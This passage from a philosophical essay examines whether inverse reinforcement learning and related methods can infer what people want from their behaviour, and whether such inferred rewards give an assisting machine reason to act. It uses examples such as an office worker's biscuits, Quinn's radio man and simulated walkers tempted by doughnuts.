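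Armstrong and Mindermann accept that no sensible person would seriously consider the pairs in the table, and conclude that sensible people must be relying on something other than observation and simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that the office worker probably doesn't want the opposite of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, because they usually agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Some of this agreement may come from introspection, since people have independent evidence of their own desires and can compare it with their behaviour. But they still have to assume that other people resemble them.

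An observer might also look inside the person's head. In an appendix to the paper, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. As with the two tins, opposite desires combine with opposite beliefs to produce the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But we would need to know which parts of the program represented the cards, and this is much harder to find out in a brain.

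### What restores recovery, and at what price

Researchers can recover a single reward function if they add enough assumptions, for example by fixing some of the rewards in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* contains such a theorem for the noisily rational model. Exactly one reward function fits if the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward for one action in each state. Instead of the reward for one action, the observer can know a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Economists have long made a similar assumption, often that doing nothing earns zero.

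The inferred rewards are then right only if the fixed rewards are. Suppose that the office worker takes a biscuit 80% of the time after an early lunch and 50% of the time after a late one. Let β be 1, and ignore any later effects of the biscuit. If the observer assumes that going without is always worth 0, a biscuit is worth 1.39 after an early lunch and 0 after a late one, so late lunches spoil her appetite. If he assumes instead that a biscuit is always worth 1, going without is worth −0.39 after an early lunch and 1 after a late one, so early lunches make it unpleasant to go without. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour at the tin. But her average reward is higher after an early lunch on the first assumption (1.1 against 0) and after a late one on the second (1.0 against 0.7), so a manager who wanted to set her lunch hour for her benefit would choose differently depending on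 the assumption.

Another way is to watch people in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can recover a perfect planner's rewards, except for their zero point and scale, by seeing what the planner would do under every possible set of transition probabilities. The colleague uses the same idea when he moves the tin away from the people by the kettle. But the result requires perfect planning. A planner that ignores the rewards can produce any behaviour in any number of environments, so observing more environments does not help someone who knows nothing about the planner.

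Gaps in the observer's knowledge of a person's beliefs would also limit this method. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a related problem for AI systems. They assume that the observer knows the system's goal, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where he has watched it. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments whose effects are related to blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed. Bellot and his co-authors construct two sets of beliefs that agree about everything observed so far. In the first, treatment A would succeed for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. In the second, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. So the observer cannot tell which treatment the system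 would choose, even though he knows its goal.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that the observer can sometimes use behaviour to rule out particular decisions in a new environment. In the medical example, the observer can conclude only that the system's expected success rate for B minus its rate for A lies between −40 and 80 percentage points. The system therefore can't expect A's success rate to be more than 40 points higher than B's, but it may still prefer A. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if the conditions of the new environment were already common in the old one.

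The most common approach is to assume a model of how people make mistakes. The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random, so it gives wrong results when they are systematic. Suppose a biscuit gives the office worker 2 units of pleasure now and 2.3 units of discomfort later, but at the tin she counts the discomfort at only half its proper weight. Taking a biscuit then seems better to her than not taking one by 2 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.85, and with β equal to 1 she takes one 70% of the time. Fitting the noisily rational model to her choices would imply that a biscuit benefits her by 0.85, although with the discomfort at full weight it leaves her worse off by 0.3.

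Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to neglect the future. Such a model can recover the person's preferences if it includes the bias she has. Researchers can also learn about someone's planner from tasks where they already know the rewards, then use it to infer her rewards elsewhere, if she makes the same kinds of mistake in both. These methods still need assumptions, but they replace a very general one with a more specific one that is easier to check. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still list the variety of reward functions that can explain the same behaviour among the basic problems facing economists and computer scientists.

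### The principle of charity

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a stranger. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what her words mean. If she says the same sentence whenever it rains, she may mean that it is raining, or she may mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that she is mostly right, by his own standards, and working out what her words mean from there. Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*.

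Lewis applied the idea to desires in a 1974 essay with the same title. He asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that they should be roughly those Karl ought to have, with allowance for the mistakes we would expect from someone with his history. "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) explains why fitting Karl's behaviour is not enough. We assume that people want a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, one that lasts an even number of weeks. Yet the second desire may fit what most people do just as well.

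Charity would rule out the three pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's table. If the office worker wanted nothing, she would have no reasons for what she does. If she wanted only to follow her rule, she would have a desire we could not make sense of. If she wanted the opposite of everything she did, she would be wholly irrational. Charity also supports the assumption that β is positive. Charity is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though Davidson would not say that an observer chooses to add it. He thought we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to a creature we could not find largely reasonable.

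Charity only requires an interpreter to treat people as reasonable on the whole, so it leaves many particular cases open. A smoker may want to stop and keep failing, or he may think the pleasure is worth the risk, and in either case he can be reasonable in most of what he does. Charity also relies on the interpreter's own idea of what is reasonable. A liberal and a conservative could each interpret the preacher charitably and still reach different conclusions about what he wants.

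Using recovered preferences as evidence of reasons can also be circular. Lewis's interpreter assumes from the start that Karl mostly wants what he ought to want, so finding that Karl mostly desires worthwhile things would not show that desires are a good guide to what is worthwhile. The interpreter could still learn about a particular case. If he assumes that Karl generally has sensible desires, and sees him cross the city every week to visit one library, he has some evidence that the library is worth visiting.

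### Finding a preference and showing that it matters

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's principle that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They treat a person's behaviour as what is and her reward function as what ought to be. But whether the office worker likes biscuits or company is a fact about her psychology, so it also belongs to what is. It is hard to infer from her behaviour because several causes would produce the same behaviour, just as several infections would produce the same cough. Hume's problem arises later, when we know that she likes biscuits and ask whether this gives her a reason to eat one.

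More observation can help an observer infer someone's preferences, but it cannot answer Hume's question. An observer can also know what someone has reason to do even if she cannot identify the person's preferences. A doctor may be unable to discover whether a patient is avoiding the clinic because he fears the needle or the diagnosis, yet be quite sure that the patient has good reason to have his infection treated.

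The claim that a robot might do half as much harm as the worst possible mistake also confuses what a person prefers with what is good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure harm by the person's true reward function. That is a natural standard for a machine meant to give people what they want, but it assumes that an outcome is bad for a person to the extent that it scores badly on that function. If the office worker liked biscuits only because of childhood advertising, and they gave her no pleasure, a robot that failed to bring her one would score badly by this measure, though it might not have harmed her.

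## Whether reward inference treats dispositions as reasons

The office's snack robot uses the office worker's trips to the tin to estimate a reward function, and then uses that function to decide what to bring her. Even if the estimate is right, someone has to explain why the robot should bring her whatever scores well on it. Critics of IRL say that its supporters have not done so. Their charge has five steps:

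1. An inferred reward function is a hypothesis that explains what a person does.
2. An assisting machine uses the function as a measure of what to bring about for her.
3. Its designers are justified in this only if there is reason to bring about outcomes that score well, or if such outcomes at least tend to be worth bringing about.
4. The function can explain her behaviour whether or not this is so.
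5. The designers therefore need a further premise, and the success of the explanation does not provide it.

The conclusion is modest, because several premises could connect dispositions to reasons. A designer who accepted the constitutive claim could say that the office worker's tendency to take biscuits is already a reason to bring her one. A designer who accepted only the evidential claim could say that people usually choose things that do them good. IRL treats dispositions as reasons only if its users rely on the constitutive claim, or act as though it were true without noticing that they need a premise.

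Some uses of IRL need no such premise, including the two that Ng and Russell described: explaining natural behaviour and teaching a machine a skill. A biologist can explain a bee's route by working out how the bee weighs nectar against flying distance, without deciding whether it has good reasons for taking that route. An engineer who uses a careful driver's journeys to teach a car has already decided that careful driving is worth teaching. The premise is needed when a machine also relies on behaviour to decide which ends to serve.

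### Machines scored by a person's reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in a simple proposal for making machines helpful, in which a robot watches a person, learns her reward function and acts on it. The first is that the robot would take on her desires as its own. Someone who makes coffee every morning shows that she wants coffee, but a robot that copied her reward function would want coffee for itself. The paper corrects this by giving the robot the fixed aim of increasing *her* reward. The second fault is that a person who makes her coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and let it try.

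 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would rather have the person and the robot work together, so they describe the situation as a game with two players. A parameter θ says which of many possible reward functions is the person's. She knows θ from the start, while the robot has only probabilities for it. Each player sees what the other does, and at each step both receive the same score:

R(s, a, b; θ),

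where s is the situation, a is her action and b is the robot's. Because they share the score, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither has this as a separate aim.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is above one half. If it began by treating every value of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but if the robot takes this as a sign that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, a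 gain of 3.2.

In this example, she makes the staple partly to inform the robot, so an observer who took her choice as a plain sign of what she wanted would misread her. The game therefore allows for more than dispositions. But it settles the disputed question by definition, since the robot succeeds exactly when R is high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove theorems about how the players can achieve a high R. They do not argue that a reward function inferred from behaviour measures what is worth doing for someone, and their theorems do not depend on that claim.

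In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The third principle is a claim about evidence. Russell allows that the connection between choices and preferences may be very complicated, and he does not say that a tendency to choose something makes it worth having. The normative premise is in the first principle, and the third cannot explain why a machine should realise people's preferences.

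### The radio man's helper

Suppose that engineers lend a helper of this kind to Quinn's radio man, who turns on radios without seeing or feeling anything in favour of it. The helper watches him pass 20 radios that are off, and he turns on 19. On the noisily rational model:

βΔ = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94.

If β is 1, turning a radio on is better for him by 2.94 than leaving it off. The 20 observations do not show whether the reward comes from the radio's being on or from his turning it on. If it comes from the radio's being on, the helper should switch on the radios he has not reached yet, but if it comes from his turning them on, the helper should go ahead of him and switch radios off so that he can turn them on.

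If Quinn is right, neither activity does anything that the man has reason to want. The helper's uncertainty does not protect him, because every plausible estimate favours radios. A 95% confidence interval for his chance of turning on a radio is about 75% to 99.9%, which puts βΔ between 1.1 and 6.7, and more observations would only make the helper more confident. Corrections do not help either, because if the helper switched off a radio by mistake, the man would turn it on again, and the helper would count this as further evidence of what he wanted.

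The game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that the person knows her own reward function. The radio man knows his disposition only from watching himself, so he has nothing to teach the helper. A designer can fairly say that the method wasn't built for such a person, but the helper still can't tell from the 19 radios whether he loves their sound.

The example of the imaginary man shows only that the premise the designers need can be false when the model fits perfectly, which is not a reason to reject a useful method. How often the premise is false for real people depends on how many of their choices resemble the office worker's choices about biscuits in the fortnight after her lunch moved.

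### Deriving "ought" from "is"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that designers who take values straight from observation make a logical mistake, because they try to derive "ought" from "is". They propose that a machine should test its plans against ethical principles and use observation to establish the facts to which those principles apply. For example, one principle might forbid a machine to interfere with people's plans, and the machine would observe people to learn what those plans were.

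Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also argues that machines cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. Designers who want a machine to learn from good examples have to decide whose behaviour qualifies, and whether to leave out sociopaths and fanatics. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any "weight or authority" of their own. He allows that satisfying them may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, but lists three problems. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone with few opportunities may stop wanting what she lacks.

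The missing premise, that preferences indicate pro tanto reasons, could survive the problem of malice. A man who wants to see his neighbour fail might enjoy it, so he may have some reason to bring it about, and the main objection comes from the neighbour's interests. Adaptation is more damaging to the premise. A woman who has never tried to get an education, because she has never thought it possible, may have a strong reason to want one. Her behaviour gives little sign of this reason, so a machine guided by her choices would miss it.

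Gabriel considers aligning machines with the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. He points out that designers would then have to correct the preferences they observed, so they could not rely on observation alone. He adds that an informed person could still have worthless aims, citing Quinn and giving the example of someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass even though this harms his health and relationships.

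Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the logical objection most forcefully. He says that a person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or social conformity, may have misunderstood the options, or may be trying to influence what the machine does later. He concludes that no amount of behavioural data could resolve this, because what someone chose is logically distinct from what ought to be chosen. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he conflates finding a preference with showing that it matters. An observer can test for misunderstanding by explaining the options again, and for conformity by sending the onlookers away.

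Designers can reply that they derive an "ought" from facts together with a normative assumption, not from facts alone. A doctor reasons legitimately in this way when she recommends a drug because trials show that it works, since she also assumes that her patient's health is worth protecting. A designer can likewise assume that people tend to choose what is worth having, and treat an inferred reward as a fallible estimate of what is worth having. This evidential claim is a better basis for an assisting machine than the constitutive claim.

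Spizzirri thinks that such replies only move the gap elsewhere, because designers who assume a person has a utility function and try to estimate it have already made a normative commitment. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale could represent them. This objection is partly off target, since whether someone's preferences fit on a single scale is largely a question about her psychology. But it contains a good point about uncertainty. The robot in an assistance game is unsure *which* reward function is the person's, but it assigns no probability to that function being a poor guide to what is worth doing for her. This is why the radio man's helper could be so cautious about the numbers and still spend its day on radios.

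Designers could add that possibility, but the helper would then need evidence about it from outside the behaviour in question. Spizzirri concedes that if there are objective moral facts, the problem becomes estimating them, and asks how anyone would know that an estimate was right. Hausman's platitudes about health and enjoyment partly answer this, because designers can check some choices against them. The evidential reply can therefore supply the missing premise, but the designers have to state it and support it for the people and choices concerned.

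### Respect for a person's choices

Designers could instead say that they do not need to claim anything about what the person has reason to want. A waiter has a reason to bring a customer the fish she ordered because she chose it, and he does not have to think that she has good reason to prefer fish. On this view, the third step of the charge is mistaken about what justifies serving people's preferences. A machine can serve them because people are entitled to run their own lives.

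The economist John Harsanyi defended "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is her own wants and preferences. But he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded malicious preferences when judging what is good for society. So even a principle this favourable to preferences does not give authority to everything in a record of behaviour.

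The waiter's customer also made a decision and told him about it, while the radio man's helper has only a pattern of behaviour to go on. Respect for the man may well require other people to let him turn on his own radios, but it is much less clear that it requires anyone to turn them on for him. Likewise, the office worker may want to decide each afternoon whether to have a biscuit, and a robot that decides for her based on her past choices could take away something she cares about.

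How much this matters depends on what the machine does. If the robot puts a biscuit on her desk and she can send it back, she keeps control and suffers only a small annoyance. If it pays part of her wages into a pension because she usually accepts the default, she may not find out for years. Respect for choice therefore gives designers a good premise when a machine carries out requests or makes offers that people can easily refuse. When a machine acts before a person decides, designers have to assume that their estimate captures something she would stand by, so they again need a link between her behaviour and what matters to her.

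### Whether a goal is more than a disposition

Another reply is that a reward function describes a goal, which is more than a tendency to act. A machine that imitated the radio man would copy his movements, but one that inferred his goal could predict that he would take the stairs to reach silent radios on a higher floor if the lift were broken. If he has a goal, it may seem wrong to say that the machine has mistaken a bare disposition for something worth serving.

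But the radio man does have a goal in this sense, since he goes about turning on radios intelligently, even though he sees nothing good in having them on. A helper who infers this goal learns how his behaviour would change with his circumstances, but does not learn whether the goal matters.

The behaviour may not show that the person has a goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as completing patterns, somewhat as a language model continues a text. In effect, a person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and draws the answer from culture and experience. The office worker might take a biscuit because that is what people in her office do while the kettle boils. An engineer could still fit a reward function to her choices, but the function would summarise the custom and need not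 identify any goal she had.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect what people do, but claim that their theory explains this more simply than theories that start from rewards. This is questionable because a mind already stocked with a whole culture is not obviously a simple starting point. Their theory also allows for preferences, since they say that tastes develop through experience and social life. Even if their theory is no simpler, pattern completion might account for the same behaviour. If it does, a reward function that fits the behaviour well is weak evidence that a person has the corresponding goal.

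Ambiguous words make the gap between dispositions and reasons easy to overlook. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement that one option is better all things considered. Researchers likewise use "reward" for what is desirable in itself, for a biological signal that helps an animal learn, for the usefulness of a step towards something else, and for the goal of a task. A designer could therefore start with a reward that summarises dispositions and later mistake it for a judgement of what is best.

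Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that expected utility theory covers how to pursue the preferences people have, but not which basic preferences are acceptable. Those preferences come from people's values and reasons. They conclude that a machine should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. This proposal openly adds a normative premise. A good human assistant who noticed the radio man's habit would probably ask him about it before touching a radio. The requirement to ask comes from the standard, and the man's behaviour is only the occasion for applying it.

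### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that people judge an action by much more than what an observer can see. People also consider the person's intentions and reasons, which norms applied, and what she would have done in other circumstances. A robot might learn by watching that people stand in a line. Asked what it is doing, it could describe what it has learned, say that it is waiting for a ticket, or explain how lines work. Describing what it has learned would not be enough to justify its place in the line. Arnold and colleagues say that even a learner that saw the right behaviour in every situation might know what to do without knowing why.

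They illustrate a related danger with a simulated shop. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, which loses 100 points if caught shoplifting. Buying the trinket gains the agent 30 points, minus a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop. Stealing it gains 60 − 100q points on average, where q is the chance of being caught. The agent does better by stealing whenever q is below about 30%, and a machine that used IRL to learn from such an agent would learn to steal.

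This is a serious objection to using observed behaviour as a model of ethical conduct, but a weaker one to the evidential claim. The thief does have a reason to take the trinket, which is worth $60 to it, and the reasons against stealing come mainly from the shopkeeper's claims. A machine could correctly infer what a customer wanted and still refuse to steal it, but the example shows that its designers would need to add a rule against theft.

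Arnold and colleagues favour a hybrid of learning and explicit norms. The same researchers, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, later tested part of the idea in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), using a simulated robot that had to care for a patient only while it had the patient's consent. At each step the patient had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The robot had to remember the latest signal, but its description of the current situation did not include signals from earlier steps. In each of 500 trials, a standard IRL program learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. The resulting robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of its steps.

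Kasenberg and colleagues accept that recording the latest signal as part of the situation would solve the problem here. But they argue that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past mattered, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm. The experiment therefore supports their view that designers need some knowledge of what is relevant, although the failure comes from a lack of memory and would occur with any task that depended on earlier events.

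Their own method infers norms from behaviour. It looks for a short logical formula that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. For the radio man, a good candidate is:

Always, if a radio is off, then at the next step it is on.

He satisfies this 19 times out of 20, far more often than someone acting at random would. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he is obliged to turn on radios. Kasenberg and colleagues say that an observer can usefully attribute a norm even to an agent that is only maximising rewards. A norm in their sense is thus a regularity that helps to predict and copy behaviour. To conclude that anyone ought to follow it, we need the same further premise as we do for a reward.

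### Asking and correcting

The radio man's helper could ask him whether he wants the radios on. Researchers have extended the noisily rational model to what people say, treating a statement as another choice that is more likely to be right than wrong. Whether this helps depends on which explanations of his behaviour the designers have allowed for.

Suppose the helper begins with two equally likely hypotheses. One is that the man wants radios on and turns on 95% of them. The other is that he is indifferent, in which case the noisily rational model predicts that he will turn on half. He turns on 19 radios out of 20, which is about 20,000 times as likely if he wants them on. He then says, truthfully, that he doesn't want them on. If the helper assumes such answers are right 99 times in 100, his answer divides the odds by 99. This leaves odds of about 200 to 1 that he wants the radios on, so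 the helper carries on.

Now suppose the designers add a third hypothesis, that he is indifferent but has a habit of turning on 95% of radios whatever his rewards are. The habit predicts his behaviour exactly as well as the desire does, so only his answer distinguishes between them. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds are now 99 to 1 in favour of the habit, and the helper can leave the radios alone.

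The question was therefore useful only once the designers had accepted that a person can be strongly disposed to do something without preferring it. Designers must also decide how far to trust what people say. The smoker who insists that she wants to stop may be reporting her considered view, or saying what she thinks the helper ought to hear. Corrections raise the same question, because they are also behaviour, and the person making them may be tired, ill-informed or mistaken. Spizzirri makes this point about systems that keep learning after their release, since the newer data is still about what people do.

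Speech and correction can still supply much of what the record of choices lacks. If a man says he loves the feel of velvet, the helper learns of an experience that most philosophers would accept as giving him some reason to touch it. If he says he feels nothing about radios, the helper learns something his behaviour could not have shown. The designers still have to supply the premise that a liking matters and a bare habit does not.

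### Values that depend on other values

One way to model more of a person's thinking is to represent what she wants things *for*. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the problem that people care about far more than their behaviour ever shows. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. People can still predict such preferences in strangers, because a scorpion threatens other things that almost everyone wants.

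De Font-Reaulx describes a woman, Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she wants it only because it makes flu less likely. He proposes a model in which the value of an outcome o to a person is:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if o does not, according to the person's beliefs.

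Suppose the office worker gets nothing from a biscuit itself, but being alert at six o'clock is worth 10 to her and being tired is worth 0. When she has lunch at eleven, she thinks a biscuit raises her chance of being alert from 40% to 90%, so it is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to her. When her lunch moves to one o'clock and she realises her chance is 90% either way, the biscuit is worth nothing to her. A robot that had learned only that biscuits were worth 5 would keep bringing them, but one that had learned she ate them to be alert at six could stop.

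This is a considerable improvement, and like ordinary talk about reasons, it captures the fact that people do one thing for the sake of another. However, the model uses her beliefs, so if she had not yet realised that she no longer needed the biscuits, their value to her in the model would still be 5. De Font-Reaulx leaves this problem open. He asks whether a machine should help someone to smoke if she values smoking only because she falsely believes it barely affects her health.

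Explanations in the model also have to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's remark that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. For Anscombe, a series of "why" questions has to end with something the person sees as good. In the model it ends with a number, r(o), which can be positive for anything. The model would have to treat having radios on as a basic value for the radio man. De Font-Reaulx explicitly takes values to be psychological facts, so he explains how to find a person's ends but doesn't claim to show that they are worth pursuing.

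Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting people's behaviour on the assumption that they reason as well as their limited time and attention allow. A habit can then be a way to avoid the effort of planning. This fits the office worker who, in the fortnight after her lunch moved, still follows a plan that used to make sense. The observer gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, and tries to work out how they would act if they were better informed and more reflective. This is a statistical version of the principle of charity, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the difficulty of separating goals from mistakes. But an interpreter who assumes that the radio man is avoiding the effort of planning has to say what the plan is for, and the case gives no purpose for it.

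Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the results if she can, and then chooses. If a friend shows her a bad poem, for example, praising it might score well for kindness but badly for honesty. If she has no settled way to weigh these standards, a machine should not invent a ranking for her. Because decisions alone may reveal too little about such standards, they suggest using language models to help work out what people mean by words like "honest" and "helpful". They add, correctly, that reasons can justify an action even if they did not cause it, but a machine could then justify someone's behaviour with reasons she doesn't hold.

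### Asking people for their reasons

A more direct approach is to ask people what they value and why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that revealed preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who puts work before friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. They add that economists who filter out these influences rely on judgements that the preferences do not supply. Even a questionnaire about preferences requires some theory of value to select from the infinitely many comparisons it could include.

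Edelman and colleagues therefore want machines to represent values in a more structured form, with their justifications. They describe a method by Oliver Klingefjord and co-workers in which a language model interviews people about a difficult decision and records what they would pay attention to when making it. One question was how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method aims to identify the considerations that matter to people, rather than slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". It counts a consideration as a value only if it is part of living well, so wanting to get rich to buy other things does not qualify.

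If an interviewer asked the radio man what he attended to when he turned on a radio, he would say that it had been off. The man could not connect this with anything he thought important, so the interviewer would probably record no value. The method matches Quinn's verdict because its designers built in a view about what values are. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they take a stance on the form of values, while trying to leave the content open. Someone who thought that satisfying any preference was good in itself would object that they had simply excluded the man's preference. But their premise is at least explicit, so others can examine it.

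Interviews have their own weaknesses. The small child who wants mashed carrots cannot explain what is good about them, and Huckleberry Finn, asked whether he ought to help Jim, would have given the wrong answer. People can also fluently give reasons for a choice they did not make, as those who praised the earrings of a woman they had not chosen did. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system which stores values as plain text may record its own suggestions as the user's values when the user just accepts them. An interview conducted by a language model runs a similar risk. Edelman and colleagues describe work of this kind as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

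They suggest that one value improves on another if, in the person's own judgment, it corrects an error or omission. This allows for progress even if the interviewer doesn't know the right answer, but it cannot correct a mistake that the person has no way to notice. If the office worker said that she took biscuits for the fibre, because her health mattered to her, the robot would have her reason in her own words, but it would still have to check the packet to find out whether the biscuits contained fibre.

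## Tests and deployments of systems that act on observed behaviour

The robot's designers could check an inference about what the office worker wants only if they already knew what she wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains how this limits experiments on reward inference. To test whether a program can infer volunteers' reward functions from their behaviour, researchers would first have to work out those reward functions themselves, and if they were wrong about people's biases, they would never find out.

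Most researchers therefore simulate people. They write a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour, show the behaviour to a program, and compare the reward it infers with the one they wrote. This tests the recovery claim, but it cannot show that the reward matters. A researcher could give a simulated radio man one point for every radio that is on, and a program that recovered this reward would get a perfect score.

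Researchers studying a real product have no correct record of what its users want, so they can only compare one measure of it with another, such as users' clicks with their survey answers.

### Choosers who give in to temptation or lack information

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates people walking to lunch through a small town. The planner divides the value of a meal by 1 + kd, where d is the delay before eating and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 4 and is three steps away, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8 and is five steps away. At the start the café looks better, since 8/6 is more than 4/4. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps further on, the doughnut looks better, since 4/1 is more than 8/3. A naive walker sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut.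 A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, and on the other took a long way round to the café. A model that does not allow for temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random lapse. The model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compared this model with human judges instead of a fixed reward. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) also thought that he preferred the café, too few to distinguish the result from an even split. The result suggests that many people look beyond which option someone chooses most often, but not that most would favour the café. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

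Their model also equates the walker's preference with the value he gives each meal before any discount for delay, which assumes that this valuation is the one that counts.

A person's ignorance can mislead a program that infers her preferences as badly as temptation can. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant but does not know that she could reach it by cutting through an unlocked building. They simulated walkers who were unaware of such shortcuts in three mazes. In the hardest case, the walker could reach her preferred goal in only one maze and went to the other goal in the remaining two. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that she knew about the shortcuts, confidently inferred the wrong preference, while a program that inferred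 her knowledge and her preference together identified the preference correctly.

Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people, whose answers were much closer to the second program's. The researchers had chosen the walkers' rewards, so the participants' answers could be right or wrong, unlike those of the judges in the doughnut test. But the successful second program considered only whether the walker understood the shortcuts, whereas an observer of real people would first have to think of what those people might not know.

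### Learning a person's biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to a love of immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoyed writing late into the night. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. To avoid guessing the bias in advance, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to learn the planner from behaviour.

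The researchers used mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven squares in each maze. Six kinds of simulated person moved through them: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, one that gave in to temptation, one that planned around it, one that was too confident about where its moves would take it, and one that was not confident enough. Each kind also had a noisy version. After a program had inferred the rewards, the researchers found the best route under those inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected. They also tested how well each program predicted moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

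| How the program modelled planning | Share of possible reward collected | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 69% |

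The figures are averages over the twelve kinds of simulated person. The program in the last row predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. It collected the same 2.6% whichever kind of person it had watched, which suggests that its planner had learned to reproduce the moves while ignoring the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this kind of explanation of behaviour. A company that judged its model of users only by how well it predicted their behaviour would have picked this program.

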